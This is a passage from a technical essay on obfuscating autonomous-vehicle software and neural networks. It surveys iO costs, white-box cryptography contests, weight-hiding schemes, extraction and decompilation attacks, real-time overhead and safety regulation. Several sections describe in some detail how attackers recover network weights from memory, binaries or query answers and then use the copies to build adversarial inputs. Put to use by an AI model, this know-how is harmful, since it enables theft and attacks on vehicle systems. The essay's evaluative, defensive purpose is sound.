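For now, running time is a much bigger obstacle than the assumptions. Tesla's computer has about 28 milliseconds to process each frame. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) estimates that the rigorous schemes have a running time above λ^10, where λ is a security setting of about 100. That is at least 10^20 steps, or roughly 3,000 years on a processor that does a billion steps a second. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, he says a realistic estimate is longer than the lifetime of the universe.

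Much of this overhead comes from how these schemes read their input. They build on functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder compute one function of an encrypted input and learn nothing else about it. To get iO from functional encryption, the older schemes run the whole encryption procedure inside a decryption, once for every input bit. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) avoids this. The obfuscator publishes two matrices for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and whoever runs the program multiplies together the matrices that match the input.

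In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Suegami and his co-authors estimate that this makes the conversion at least 2^118 times faster. It now accounts for less than 10^-31 percent of the total running time. The rest of the computation is so long that even if the conversion took only a nanosecond, the total would exceed 10^24 seconds, about two million times the age of the universe. Buterin describes Diamond iO's running time as "planetary", which seems to be an understatement. The paper says that iO "remains far from practical".

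The team has also built part of the design. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. The maker would obfuscate the circuit once, at the factory, so the six hours might be tolerable, but the file would have to go into every car. A 4-bit circuit also has so few possible inputs that an analyst could try them all.

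Even this result makes the method look better than it is. According to Suegami's 2025 slides, *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, the implementation at the time encrypted only a fixed key instead of the whole circuit, supported only linear operations, and used security settings that might be too optimistic. The design also relies on a new assumption, all-product LWE, and a recent one, evasive LWE. Other researchers have already attacked some versions of evasive LWE.

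PSE's project roadmap, *Machina iO*, set a target of at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026 and described this as the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table. `should_brake` has 64 input bits. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 80,000, and a driving network needs much larger pictures from several cameras. Better theory may not help much. Jain, Jin and colleagues explain in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* that today's best methods make the size of the obfuscated program depend on the size of the input, not on how long the program runs. This suits a program that calculates for hours on a short input, but a driving stack has to process large inputs quickly.

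### What perfect hiding would leave in view

Even if all these problems were solved and a carmaker had a perfect virtual black box, an analyst could still run the program, because the definition allows any number of queries. Trying different gaps would then reveal the two-second rule. A large planner would be better protected, although a rival might still train a rough copy of a network on its recorded outputs.

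Buterin also points out that obfuscation can't prevent a program from being copied. A thief could copy an entire driving stack to an identical computer and use it without reading any of it. Hiding the program also doesn't protect the messages that go in and out, so the Korean drivers could still have used their devices even if the driving code had been unreadable.

### Hiding only a key

White-box cryptography has the narrower goal of hiding a key blended into the code, even from an analyst who can watch every step.

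The cipher AES, for example, combines a byte of data `x` with a byte of key `k` and looks up the result in a public table S. A white-box version can merge the two steps into a new table, T[x] = S[x XOR k], so that `k` never appears in memory. This alone doesn't hide `k`, because the first entry, T[0], is S[k], and anyone can look that up in the public table to find `k`. Designers therefore scramble each table's output with a secret code and build the next table to unscramble it.

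However, the scrambling leaves traces. One type of attack records the values in memory over many runs and looks for the key guess that best matches them statistically. Another changes a value during the calculation and compares the faulty output with the correct one. *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates* (Treff, 2019) classifies both as automated attacks, which need little reverse engineering.

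WhibOx is a public contest in which designers submit white-box programs and anyone can try to extract the keys. Its organizers started it because companies, mainly in copy protection and mobile payments, were relying on secret, home-made designs (WhibOx). In 2017 attackers broke all 94 AES programs submitted. The strongest lasted 28 days, according to the encyclopedia article *White box cryptography*. Design skill seems to matter, since in 2019 a University of Luxembourg team scored more than four times as much as the runner-up.

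The contest then switched to ECDSA, a signature method that a car might use to prove its identity to a server. No program in the 2021 edition survived more than two days. In 2024 the most successful attackers, a team mostly from Germany's federal office for information security, broke 46 programs. The same team came second among the designers, behind the security company IDEMIA. The matching scores suggest that each team broke the other's best design.

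A commercial product would probably last longer than these times suggest. In 2017, for instance, contest entrants had to submit plain C source code that took no more than a second to run on average, while a vendor can add other layers of obfuscation and tie the program to one device. A car can also keep the key out of the program altogether by storing it in a separate security chip, which the contest doesn't allow.

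### Strength without a proof

Some researchers now hope to reach strong obfuscation by trial and error. In a method called local mixing, they turn a program into a circuit of gates that can run backwards, add junk gates, and repeatedly swap small groups of gates for equivalent ones. In *Obfuscation (Part III)*, Buterin compares this to the history of hash functions, which people trust without a security proof because experts spent decades attacking them in public and fixing what broke. He still calls local mixing "a wild and risky bet", and many earlier white-box designs have failed.

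No theorem shows that reverse engineering a program protected by a commercial obfuscator, such as VMProtect or Themida, requires solving a problem that mathematicians consider hard. Most commercial obfuscators also haven't faced decades of public attempts to break them. Buterin compares everyday obfuscation to the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. The comparison is fair about the missing proof, but it doesn't show that a well-protected planner could be broken in minutes, as a Caesar cipher can. Finding out requires timing capable analysts as they work on the protected program, and even then the result applies only to that version of the tool, those analysts and what they were trying to learn.

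## Can a neural network be obfuscated as code can?

An end-to-end driving system has plenty of ordinary code around its network, and all the methods described so far apply to it. But the network itself consists of a computational graph and a file of weights. The graph lists the network's operations, called operators, and the order in which data passes through them. VGG16, an image-recognition network that appears in several experiments below, has 41 operators and 138 million weights.

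Code obfuscation techniques do little to hide a neural network. Control-flow flattening hides branches, but most networks have few to hide because they run the same operators in the same order on every frame. Removing names doesn't protect the weights, which have none. An accelerator built to multiply and add can't evaluate the XORs in mixed Boolean-arithmetic, so a network disguised that way would have to run on slower general-purpose cores.

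Dynamic analysis is also easier because it doesn't require realistic camera frames. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng et al., 2025) points out that any input in the right format runs every part of a network, so a blank image would be enough.

If the maker disguises the operators or weights in a way that affects the output, something in the car has to either undo the disguise before the accelerator can use them, or correct the results afterwards.

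### Two disguises that change nothing

The network below has two layers and six weights. It takes the speed in metres per second and the gap in metres, and returns how hard to brake.

```
h1 = relu(2*speed - 1*gap)
h2 = relu(1*speed - 1*gap)
brake = 1*h1 + 3*h2
```

The function `relu` returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, `h1` is 10, `h2` is 0, and `brake` is 10. If the gap shrinks to 10 metres, `h1` is 30, `h2` is 10, and `brake` is 60. The network brakes gently when the gap is under two seconds and much harder when it is under one second.

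Swapping the neurons `h1` and `h2`, along with their weights, doesn't change the output, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. In a layer of 768 neurons, the number of possible orders has almost 1,900 digits.

Rescaling works because `relu(c*x)` equals `c*relu(x)` for any positive `c`. An obfuscator can therefore multiply the weights going into a neuron by 10 and divide the weight coming out by 10. The next version swaps the neurons, halves the weights going into one, and multiplies those going into the other by 10.

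```
p = relu(0.5*speed - 0.5*gap)
q = relu(20*speed - 10*gap)
brake = 6*p + 0.1*q
```

All six weights have changed, but with a gap of 30 metres, `p` is 0, `q` is 100, and `brake` is still 10. With a gap of 10 metres, `brake` is still 60.

This does not stop a thief from copying the second version and getting a car that brakes in exactly the same way. Rescaling may even help the thief more than the maker, since it can make a stolen network's weights look unrelated to the original's. It also hides the rule poorly. The weights of `q` are 20 and −10, the same ratio as 2 and −1, so the two-second threshold is still readable.

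### Hiding the model file

Most of the published work on protecting networks concerns phones. An app typically includes its network as a separate file, in a standard format such as Google's TFLite, together with a library that runs it. Free tools can open these files and list every operator and weight.

*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that changes both the file and the library. The tool gives every operator a random name, so that `Conv2D` (a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image) becomes something like `Tozwyu`. It moves the weights out of the file and into the library's code. It also writes false sizes into the file and adds fake connections and layers, which the modified library ignores.

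The obfuscation was tested on ten networks, none of them a driving model. Two came from Android apps, one for recognizing fruit and one for diagnosing skin cancer. The others were general-purpose networks, including an object detector and one that estimates distance from a single picture. Obfuscation left the networks' outputs unchanged, slowed them by about 1 percent, and increased their memory use by about 20 percent. The library, originally 183 MB, grew by 9 to 126 MB, mainly because it needed separate code for every renamed operator.

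The researchers then tried five existing attack tools. Three convert a model file to another format, and one parses the file's data in memory. On the original files, each of these four succeeded with nine or ten of the ten networks. Random names alone made all four fail every time. The fifth tool searches online for a public network that resembles the target, so that an attacker can study the public one instead. It found a match for eight networks both before and after renaming, but for only two once the weights had been moved out of the file, and for none with all five disguises in place.

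These tools all expected ordinary TFLite files, so the experiment mainly shows that the obfuscation stops existing tools from working. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still recover a network by reverse engineering the library, though they expect this to take a lot of manual work. They recommend obfuscating the library's code to make this harder. Code obfuscation can therefore help protect weights, even though it can't transform them directly.

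The approach hasn't changed much since. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (November 2026) also uses random operator names and compiles the weights into the library as constants, and it suggests adding code obfuscation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI on phones, lists three software methods for hiding networks: ModelObfuscator, its successor DynaMO, and CustomDLCoder, which replaces the model file with generated C or C++ code.

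### Taking the network from memory

Encrypting the file that stores a network protects its weights until the app decrypts them for use. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 popular Android apps and found 1,468 that ran networks on the phone. Of those apps, 41 percent didn't encrypt their networks.

The researchers then ran some of the apps that did protect their networks, using a standard tool to copy each app's memory, usually just before the app released it. They got the network running in 29 apps and extracted it from 18. (They give the success rate as 66 percent, but 18 out of 29 is 62 percent.) The extracted networks appeared in 347 apps. One lending app encrypted each network, packed them into an archive, and encrypted the archive too, but this didn't help because the app had to remove both layers of encryption before it could use the networks. The 11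 failures are little evidence of how strong the protection was, since the researchers deliberately kept their method simple.

Those numbers are old, and a later tool, DeMistify (2024), did better. It finds the smallest part of an app that can run the app's network and writes a script to reuse that part. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of such attacks, DeMistify succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83 percent, despite encryption and code obfuscation. A thief who reuses the app's own code this way presumably doesn't need to find the weights.

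ModelObfuscator is also weak against dynamic analysis, as some of its creators showed with a later attack (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, *DynaMO*, 2024). The library hides the weights, but it has to give each operator the correct ones when the network runs, and the attack records them then. To find fake layers, the attack makes one operator at a time pass its input through unchanged. If this doesn't affect the output, the operator is fake. On the same ten networks, the attack recovered 98.76 percent of the weights, taking 5 to 20 minutes per network.

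DynaMO, the defence in the same paper, uses the rescaling trick. It multiplies one operator's weights by a random number and cancels the effect in the weights of a later operator, which may be one of the added layers, so the original weights never appear in memory. The attack recovered only 52.52 percent of the weights against DynaMO, which again added about 1 percent to the running time.

That result overstates the protection, because it counts only weights that match the originals, and the braking network shows that a network can still work when all its weights are different. The attack tool also failed to identify about 42 percent of the operators, so its output probably wouldn't have run. But a thief who copied every operator, including the added ones, should get a working network, because the app runs the disguised network.

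Rescaling protects more if the attacker can't see the step that cancels it. Some designs give the accelerator disguised weights and correct its results inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor meant to be secret even from the device's owner. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, tested six such disguises on four language and image networks. (This is a different Zhou, at Tsinghua University.) An attacker who trained a copy from the disguised weights got about 40 percent accuracy on average, less than the 63 percent they could get without stolen weights by training a public network on a little data.

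However, the researchers found an attack that brought the copies to about 90 percent, compared with 91 percent for an attacker with the original weights. It uses the weakness visible in `q`, which is that permuting and rescaling leave the ratios between a neuron's incoming weights intact. The other disguises they studied change these ratios too little to prevent the attack. If the maker fine-tuned a public network, meaning that it trained the network further on its own data, most neurons still have nearly the same ratios as in the public version. The attacker can match the neurons in the two networks, estimate the scale of each, and correct the remaining errors with some training.

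This would be a problem for a carmaker that had fine-tuned an open model such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo. It is less clear how well the attack would work on a network trained from scratch. The Tsinghua researchers also propose a disguise that mixes neurons, which reduced the copies to about 62 percent. They tested it only against their existing attack, which they didn't adapt to the new disguise, and they don't claim that it is secure in general.

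### Decompiling a compiled network

A maker can also compile the whole network into a binary, which leaves no model file to find. The compiler turns each operator into a function and often merges several operators to save time. An ordinary decompiler would show loops full of multiplications without indicating which loop is a convolution.

Researchers built specialised decompilers for these binaries in 2022. Wu, Kim and colleagues (2022) used DnD to extract networks from real microcontrollers, then used the copies to attack the originals. BTD, the tool in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022), recovered between 99.37 and 100 percent of the weights in seven networks compiled for PC processors, including all 138 million in VGG16. Almost all the recovered networks could be recompiled into programs that behaved identically to the originals.

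BTD may have been less reliable than it seemed. Li and colleagues found that 58 percent of BTD's training examples for the TVM compiler also appeared in its test set. After they removed the overlap, BTD's average accuracy in naming operators was 55 to 80 percent, depending on the compiler version and settings. It could still recover complete networks once the researchers corrected its mistakes, but this took much longer.

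Their own tool, NeuroDeX, uses a language model (GPT-4o, released in 2024) to identify the operators from the decompiled code. Small details can be enough to identify an operator. For instance, a repeated factor of 0.020408, or about 1/49, suggests that an operator averages blocks of 7 by 7 values. NeuroDeX also runs the binary and records which memory addresses each function uses. If one function writes its output where another reads its input, the two operators must be connected. NeuroDeX then copies the weights from memory and rebuilds the network in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training networks.

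NeuroDeX rebuilt 88 binaries nearly perfectly, after the researchers fixed a few errors. Another eight were quantized, meaning the compiler had rounded the weights to less precise whole numbers. For these, the rebuilt network's top answer matched the binary's only 72 percent of the time. Quantization is common on small devices because it saves memory and time, so the 72 percent figure may be more relevant to a car. It matters less to a thief who only wants to run the network, since the quantized weights work as they are.

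All 96 binaries in the NeuroDeX experiments came from ordinary compilers, without obfuscation, and ran on general-purpose processors. Obfuscation would probably make the operators harder to identify, because the language model needs readable code. The floating-point version of MBA from Hu and colleagues is designed for compiled networks like these. It would probably hide the connections between operators less well, because they are visible in the memory addresses. In a car, the analyst would also have to work out the accelerator's instruction format, which these experiments didn't involve.

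### Rebuilding a network from its answers

Even if the maker hides the file, the code and the memory, an analyst who can choose the inputs and read exact outputs may still be able to calculate the weights.

In the braking network, for example, the analyst holds the speed at 20 metres per second and raises the gap from zero. At first, `brake` falls by 4 for every extra metre. Beyond 20 metres it falls by 1, and beyond 40 metres it stays at 0. Each change in slope marks a point where a neuron switches off. At 10 metres per second, the changes happen at 10 and 20 metres instead. One neuron must therefore switch off when the gap equals the speed, and the other when it equals twice the speed, which gives the ratios of their incoming weights. The changes in slope, 3 and 1, show how strongly each neuron affects the output.

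The analyst now knows everything about the network except the order and scale of its neurons, which make no difference to its output. Permuting and rescaling the neurons therefore can't protect against this attack.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) showed that a method of this kind works on real, though small, networks. The attack recovered a network with 100,000 weights, trained to read handwritten digits, using about three million queries and less than an hour of computing. It worked on simple networks whose only non-linear operator was ReLU, and it needed very precise outputs.

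Researchers have since relaxed several of these conditions. In 2026 they extended the attack to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images, according to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026). Others have studied the harder case in which the analyst sees only a final label, such as "dog" or "car". The running time of the first method for this, from 2024, grew exponentially with the size of the problem. Later methods seemed much faster, but *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) reports that some neurons are almost always switched on, and that finding an input that switches one off gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The paper proposes using information from later layers to get around this problem.

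One step in these attacks is to work out which side of its switching point each neuron is active on. *Normal Alignment* (September 2026) does this for every neuron without trying exponentially many combinations. But as of August, nobody had a label-only attack on convolutional networks with max pooling, a common operation that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

These attacks are still far from working on a driving network, which can have billions of weights and takes pictures from several cameras. The car's owner would usually find it easier to look for the weights in memory. Exact reconstruction would become more attractive if the hardware never exposed the weights, but even then a thief might settle for training an approximate copy on the network's outputs.

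### Using a copy without understanding it

None of these attacks shows why a network gives one cyclist more room than another. Training has already made the weights harder to interpret than most obfuscated code, but that may not matter to a thief. Sun and colleagues counted only encrypted networks as protected, reasoning that obfuscation may make a network harder to understand but doesn't prevent anyone from reusing it.

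The simplest use of a copied neural network is to run it on the same type of computer. A competitor could also fine-tune it on recordings from its own cars, perhaps to suit different cameras, and save much of the cost of training. Sun and colleagues estimated that someone who stole a neural network from a phone would save about $770,000, mostly in engineers' salaries. A driving network would presumably cost far more to develop.

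A copy also helps someone who wants to fool the original. An adversarial input is a picture altered, often very slightly, so that a network gets it wrong. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel, then change the pixels that matter most. The disguises from the start of this section don't prevent this calculation, because two networks with the same outputs respond identically to every change. For instance, at 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, widening the gap by one metre reduces `brake` by 1 in both versions.

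One method covered by *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* recovered 18 common networks with 99 percent accuracy. Adversarial inputs made with the copies cut the originals' accuracy by 89 percent on average. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) warns that a network taken from one device can help attack other devices that the attacker has never opened. Cars of the same model often run the same network, so one second-hand car computer could be enough to prepare an attack on all of them. But none of the networks in this section's experiments drove a car. A picture that fools a network on a workbench may fail on the road, where distance and light keep changing.

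Ordinary code obfuscation can still make a stolen network harder to use. The network needs its input in a particular form, which in a car may mean several camera pictures, corrected for each lens and arranged in the right order. An obfuscator can rewrite the code that prepares this input, since it is an ordinary program. Sun and colleagues found a similar defence in a malware detector whose developers had left the network unencrypted but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features it took as input. The researchers recovered the list by recording the output of the app's decryption functions.

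## What does obfuscation cost in a car?

The code that prepares camera images for a driving network runs on every frame, about 36 times a second in a recent Tesla, so any delay that obfuscation adds recurs each time. A phone user may not notice a tenth of a second, but a car at 72 km/h travels two metres in that time. Obfuscation also makes software harder to test, repair and inspect, which matters more in a car than in a game.

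### Obfuscation sold or proposed for vehicles

Software protection companies offer obfuscation to the car industry. PACE's *Protecting automotive software, algorithms, and AI* lists one product that obfuscates compiled vehicle software and guards it against tampering, another for white-box cryptography, and a third for neural networks and their weights. PACE claims that its protection lasts "for years, not hours or days", but the page gives no test results and names no carmaker.

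Licel's *Automotive app protection* is mostly about phone apps, but one short sentence near the end says the products also protect autonomous vehicle software. Licel says they help with compliance, but it lists only NIST, a US standards institute, and PSD2, an EU payments directive, neither of which is specific to cars. These pages are good evidence that carmakers can buy obfuscation, but they don't show how well it works.

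No maker of self-driving cars appears to have published an account of obfuscating its driving software. Some may do it without saying so, since they have little reason to tell reverse engineers what to expect.

The closest academic work addresses a different problem. *A Proposed Software Protection Mechanism for Autonomous Vehicular Cloud Computing* (Hataba, Sherif and Elkhouly, 2021) is about cars that lend their spare computing power to other people's programs. It aims to protect those programs from timing side channels, in which someone infers what a program is doing from how long it takes. For example, `should_brake` takes slightly longer when it writes its log message, so a precise clock could reveal its answer.

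Their defence is a compiler that changes a program's control flow and produces versions with different timing. On ARM processors, versions of simple standard programs differed clearly in timing. A year later, Hataba, Sherif and Elkhouly (2022), in *Enhanced Obfuscation for Software Protection in Autonomous Vehicular Cloud Computing Platforms*, extended the method to a wider range of programs. They reported a considerable improvement, but concluded only that the method "may provide more defense" against such attacks.

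This has little bearing on a driving stack, because its owner can read the code instead of timing it. Variable timing is also a drawback in software that has to finish on schedule.

### Slowdown and growth

The best available figures come from ordinary programs on ordinary computers. *How to Kill Symbolic Deobfuscation for Free* (2019) gives averages for 46 test programs of about 20 lines each. *XuanJia* (2026), which presents a new virtualization tool, compares existing tools on five cryptographic programs, each run 10,000 times on a desktop PC. The last column below applies each slowdown to a function that normally takes 0.2 milliseconds.

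| Obfuscation | Test programs | Times slower | Times larger | 0.2 ms becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 46 short programs | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.36 ms |
| Disguised arithmetic | 46 short programs | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.36 ms |
| Virtualization, one layer | 46 short programs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 ms |
| Virtualization, two layers | 46 short programs | 15 | 2.5 | 3 ms |
| Virtualization, three layers | 46 short programs | 1,600 | 4 | 320 ms |
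| Virtualization with Tigress | 5 cryptographic programs | 42–247 | 3–11 | 8–49 ms |
| Code Virtualizer (commercial) | 5 cryptographic programs | 2,485–12,441 | 39–82 | 0.5–2.5 s |
| VMProtect (commercial) | 5 cryptographic programs | 6,696–36,431 | 142–234 | 1.3–7.3 s |

One layer of virtualization barely slows the programs in the first set of tests but greatly slows those in the second. The 20-line programs in the first set finish almost at once, so much of their running time is probably start-up, which virtualization doesn't slow. The cryptographic programs in the second set repeat small arithmetic steps many times, and the interpreter adds work to each one. A planner that scores hundreds of possible paths would probably behave more like the cryptographic programs.

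Each extra layer may also slow a program by more than the factor of ten in Collberg's old estimate. A small password-checking exercise in *How to Kill Symbolic Deobfuscation for Free* ran 41 times slower with three layers of virtualization, 4,500 times slower with four, and 449,000 times slower with five. Each of the last two layers multiplied the running time by about 100.

The commercial tools are slower partly because they do more. According to *XuanJia*, they use many different handlers for one operation and add disguised arithmetic and decryption to each handler. The extra handlers also account for most of the growth in file size. A large driving program would presumably grow by a smaller factor than these tiny test programs, because it wouldn't need a new interpreter for every function.

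Evidence on how much flattening slows a program is mixed. *IOLLVM* (2022) reports a slowdown of only 1 percent, but its tests used small files, and according to the paper, the overhead grows with the amount of protected code. *A Modular Approach to Compile-Time Obfuscation Using Sequential Transform Passes* (Zaidenvarg, 2025) found no significant slowdown from flattening or MBA in 47 programs.

*Khaos* (2023) tested obfuscation on much larger programs, including a compiler and a video encoder. Flattening slowed them so much that the paper applied it at a 10 percent ratio when comparing speeds, and said full flattening would be unacceptable in real use. That result is probably the better guide to a driving stack. The paper's own method, which splits functions or merges unrelated ones, slowed programs by only 5 or 6 percent on average.

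### A planner with 50 milliseconds

Suppose a planner has to deliver a new path every 50 milliseconds. It normally takes 35, of which 0.2 goes to a function that decides how much room to give a cyclist. The maker considers this function valuable and virtualizes it, which makes it 100 times slower. The function then takes 20 milliseconds, so the planner needs about 55 and misses its deadline.

The cycle now takes 35 − 0.2 + 20 = 54.8 milliseconds, so the path arrives almost 5 milliseconds late. The function originally took less than 1 percent of the running time, but obfuscating it made the planner 57 percent slower. If the planner had normally taken 25 milliseconds, the new total would be 44.8 milliseconds and the path would arrive on time. An obfuscated planner that meets its deadline on one computer may therefore miss it on a slower one.

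The added delay also grows with the number of calls. If the planner compares ten possible paths and calls the function once for each, the calls take 2 milliseconds in total before obfuscation and 200 afterwards.

At 72 km/h the car travels a metre in each 50-millisecond cycle. If the planner delivers a path late, the control software might keep following the previous one or switch to a simpler fallback. One late path may do no harm, but a planner that is late in every cycle doesn't work.

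### The slowest possible run

A planner that averages 45 milliseconds can still miss its deadline at a crowded junction, where it has more objects to process. Engineers therefore need to know its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on a given processor with any allowed input. *Obtaining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds on Modern Microprocessors* (Kästner, Pister and colleagues, 2018) explains that engineers need an upper bound on this time to show that safety-relevant software meets its deadlines. *Timing Correctness in Safety-Related Automotive Software* (2011) makes the same connection for cars.

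On a processor with predictable timing, a static analysis tool can calculate the upper bound on running time. It follows the paths through the binary, calculates how often each loop can repeat, and adds up the time along the slowest path. Fast chips with several cores are less predictable, partly because the cores compete for memory. For these chips, Kästner and colleagues combine static analysis with timing measurements.

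Obfuscation hinders this kind of static analysis as well as the analyst's. Every run of the flattened `should_brake` goes through exactly four blocks, but the code contains a loop with no stated limit. If a timing tool can't follow the state variable, an engineer has to supply the limit by hand. In the virtualized version, the function is six instructions for an interpreter with five handlers. A tool that can't read the bytecode would have to time all six as if each used the slowest handler. That bound would be safe but too high, so the maker would have to reserve processor time that the function never uses. If the program decrypts the function at run time, the tool can't find the function in the file.

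With the tool in *XuanJia*, passing an error up through seven nested functions took about 150 microseconds. The paper calls such delays negligible because most programs seldom do this. That is reasonable for a desktop program, but in a car, a worst-case bound on running time has to include even rare delays.

### Choosing what to obfuscate

These costs are a strong reason to obfuscate only selected routines. *Hiding in the Particles* (2020) describes a common assumption that heavy obfuscation is for computations that run once or rarely. Zaidenvarg's tool lets programmers mark the functions they want to obfuscate and leaves the rest unchanged.

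The maker can also record how often each piece of code runs and leave the busiest parts unobfuscated. *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019) shows that the slowdown falls as more of the frequently executed code is left out. But emergency braking code seldom runs, so in a recording of normal driving it would look like code that can be obfuscated with little slowdown, even though a delay there could be worse than anywhere else. The maker would therefore have to consider how soon each piece of code must finish, as well as how often it runs.

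The inner loops of a neural network are the worst candidates for obfuscation. A network might perform a billion multiplications per frame, and adding one nanosecond to each would add a second if they ran one after another. The accelerator avoids that delay by doing thousands at once, but only if they are plain multiplications and additions. These loops also contain little worth hiding, since the secret is in the weights.

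Heavy obfuscation is better suited to the check that decides whether a paid feature is on, the code that handles keys, and the routine that decrypts the weights when the car starts. If a check takes 10 microseconds and runs once at start-up, making it 10,000 times slower adds only a tenth of a second. But none of these routines contains the planning method that a competitor would want to copy. That method is in the planner, which runs in every cycle and so would need lighter obfuscation.

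### Safety evidence for a scrambled program

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles. A maker that follows it has to collect evidence that each safety requirement is met, and to trace the requirement through the design and code to the tests. For the two-second rule, the maker would trace the written requirement to `should_brake`, and then to a test with a gap of 3000 and a speed of 2000.

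An obfuscator can break the last part of this trail. If it inlines `should_brake` in a dozen places and shuffles the pieces, the binary no longer has a function that corresponds to the requirement. Tests of the original program are still useful, but the maker has to show that the results apply to the program in the car. The standard also recommends simple code without hidden control flow. Engineers can follow that advice in the source code, but the obfuscator then complicates the code and hides its control flow.

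Compilers raise a similar problem, because a faulty one could turn correct source code into a dangerous binary. ISO 26262 therefore requires makers to assess whether a tool's mistakes could introduce a fault and how likely they are to notice it. If the risk is high enough, they have to qualify the tool, for example by testing it systematically. An obfuscator would need the same treatment. One that works inside the compiler, as OLLVM does, also changes the compiler, so evidence collected for the original compiler may no longer apply.

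*XuanJia* shows what such evidence might look like. Its tests used more than 1.1 million small cases for individual instructions and 1,000 random programs with 678,000 lines in total. In all the valid tests, the obfuscated code behaved like the original. However, the tests covered desktop processors and don't show that a program will meet its deadlines. A carmaker would have to repeat the work for its own processor and for every transformation it uses.

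The safest course is to run the final tests on the exact binary that goes into the car, but the maker's own engineers will still find the code hard to debug. The maker could instead avoid obfuscating the safety-critical parts, such as a rule-based monitor that takes over when the network's confidence is low. ISO 26262 would then require evidence that the obfuscated parts can't delay the monitor or overwrite its memory.

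Obfuscation also makes failures harder to diagnose after the car is sold. If the planner fails on the road, the error report may point to block 7 of a flattened function. Engineers need a map from that version's obfuscated code back to its source. The map would be very useful to a thief, so the maker has to guard it as carefully as the source code.

If the obfuscator makes new random choices for each update, a one-line fix can change much of the binary, which means a larger download and more retesting. If it reuses the previous choices, the two versions differ mainly where the engineers made the fix. An analyst who compares them may then find the flaw and exploit it in cars that haven't yet installed the update.

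### What the cybersecurity rules require

UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity. For each type of vehicle, the maker must assess the risks, take proportionate measures against them, and test whether the measures work. UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, requires the maker to track the software versions that affect a vehicle's approval and to protect updates against tampering. Both regulations apply in the European Union and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States.

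ISO/SAE 21434 describes the engineering work behind such a system, from the first threat analysis to monitoring for new threats after cars are on the road. It doesn't prescribe particular technologies.

None of the three requires obfuscation. A carmaker could present it as one measure against the extraction of proprietary software, which Regulation 155 lists as a threat. But the carmaker would have to explain how much obfuscation reduces the risk, which is difficult when so few tests involve cars. Giving every car a differently obfuscated program would also complicate the records under Regulation 156, because a single checksum could no longer identify the approved version.

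Regulation 155 also requires cryptographic modules to follow consensus standards unless the maker can justify an exception, as it would have to for a home-made white-box cipher. Vehicles must support forensic analysis of cyberattacks, but the regulation doesn't require that outsiders be able to do this analysis, so a maker can comply while remaining the only party that understands the data.

### Investigators and researchers on the outside

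In the Florida crash case, the hacker only had to decode the computer's records. If Tesla had obfuscated the code that writes them, working out their format would probably have been harder. An investigator trying to find out why the system didn't stop for a pedestrian it had detected might also need to read the planning code, which obfuscation would slow down.

The maker can explain its own software, but in a lawsuit it is also the defendant, so an independent check is useful, as it was in Florida.

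Attackers can also use obfuscation to hinder investigators. *Control Logic Obfuscation Attack in Industrial Control Systems* describes how someone who alters an industrial controller's program can disguise the changes and hamper the response. No comparable case in a car seems to be public. But if a car's software were already obfuscated, an investigator looking for sabotage would have to distinguish the intruder's obfuscation from the manufacturer's.

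Obfuscation also makes it harder for security researchers to find known flaws. They often search a device's binaries for functions that resemble vulnerable code in public libraries. *Khaos* reports tests of its obfuscation against such searches, using five programs common in embedded devices, including the encryption library OpenSSL. With the strongest setting, more than 80 percent of the vulnerable functions were missing from one search tool's 50 best matches. The paper presents this as a success because it also hinders attackers. But obfuscation leaves old flaws in place and makes them much harder to find for someone checking a carmaker's software.

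### Does exposed code make cars less safe?

A maker can reply that publishing readable driving code would help attackers most, because they could look for unchecked inputs, find the conditions under which the brakes ignore a command, and prepare an attack on every car of that model. Obfuscation slows this work and may give the maker time to find and fix flaws first. This argument holds only if the maker uses that time. If obfuscation also discourages the researchers who would have reported a flaw, the maker may learn of it only after an attack.

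In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Engineers now apply this principle to security in general. A well-designed signature check satisfies it, because someone who reads the code that verifies a Tesla update still can't sign a false one without the company's private key. If a braking system is safe only because nobody has found its hidden diagnostic command, it violates the principle, however well the maker has obfuscated the command.

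Even PACE, which sells obfuscation, writes of vehicle communications that "approaches based on obscurity and isolated architectures are no longer sufficient".

A maker can follow the principle that security shouldn't depend on a secret design and still obfuscate the system to gain time, as long as the system would be secure if exposed. The principle doesn't settle what to do about trade secrets. A planning method has no separate key that could stay secret if the method became public, so the maker has a legitimate reason to hide the design itself from competitors.

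That reason doesn't apply to everything in the computer. A maker could obfuscate its planner, publish the format of its crash records, and let official investigators read the original source code under a confidentiality agreement. Rivals would learn little about how the car plans its path. This arrangement would help crash investigators much more than independent researchers, who would still have to work from the obfuscated binary.

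## How do analysts undo obfuscation or go around it?

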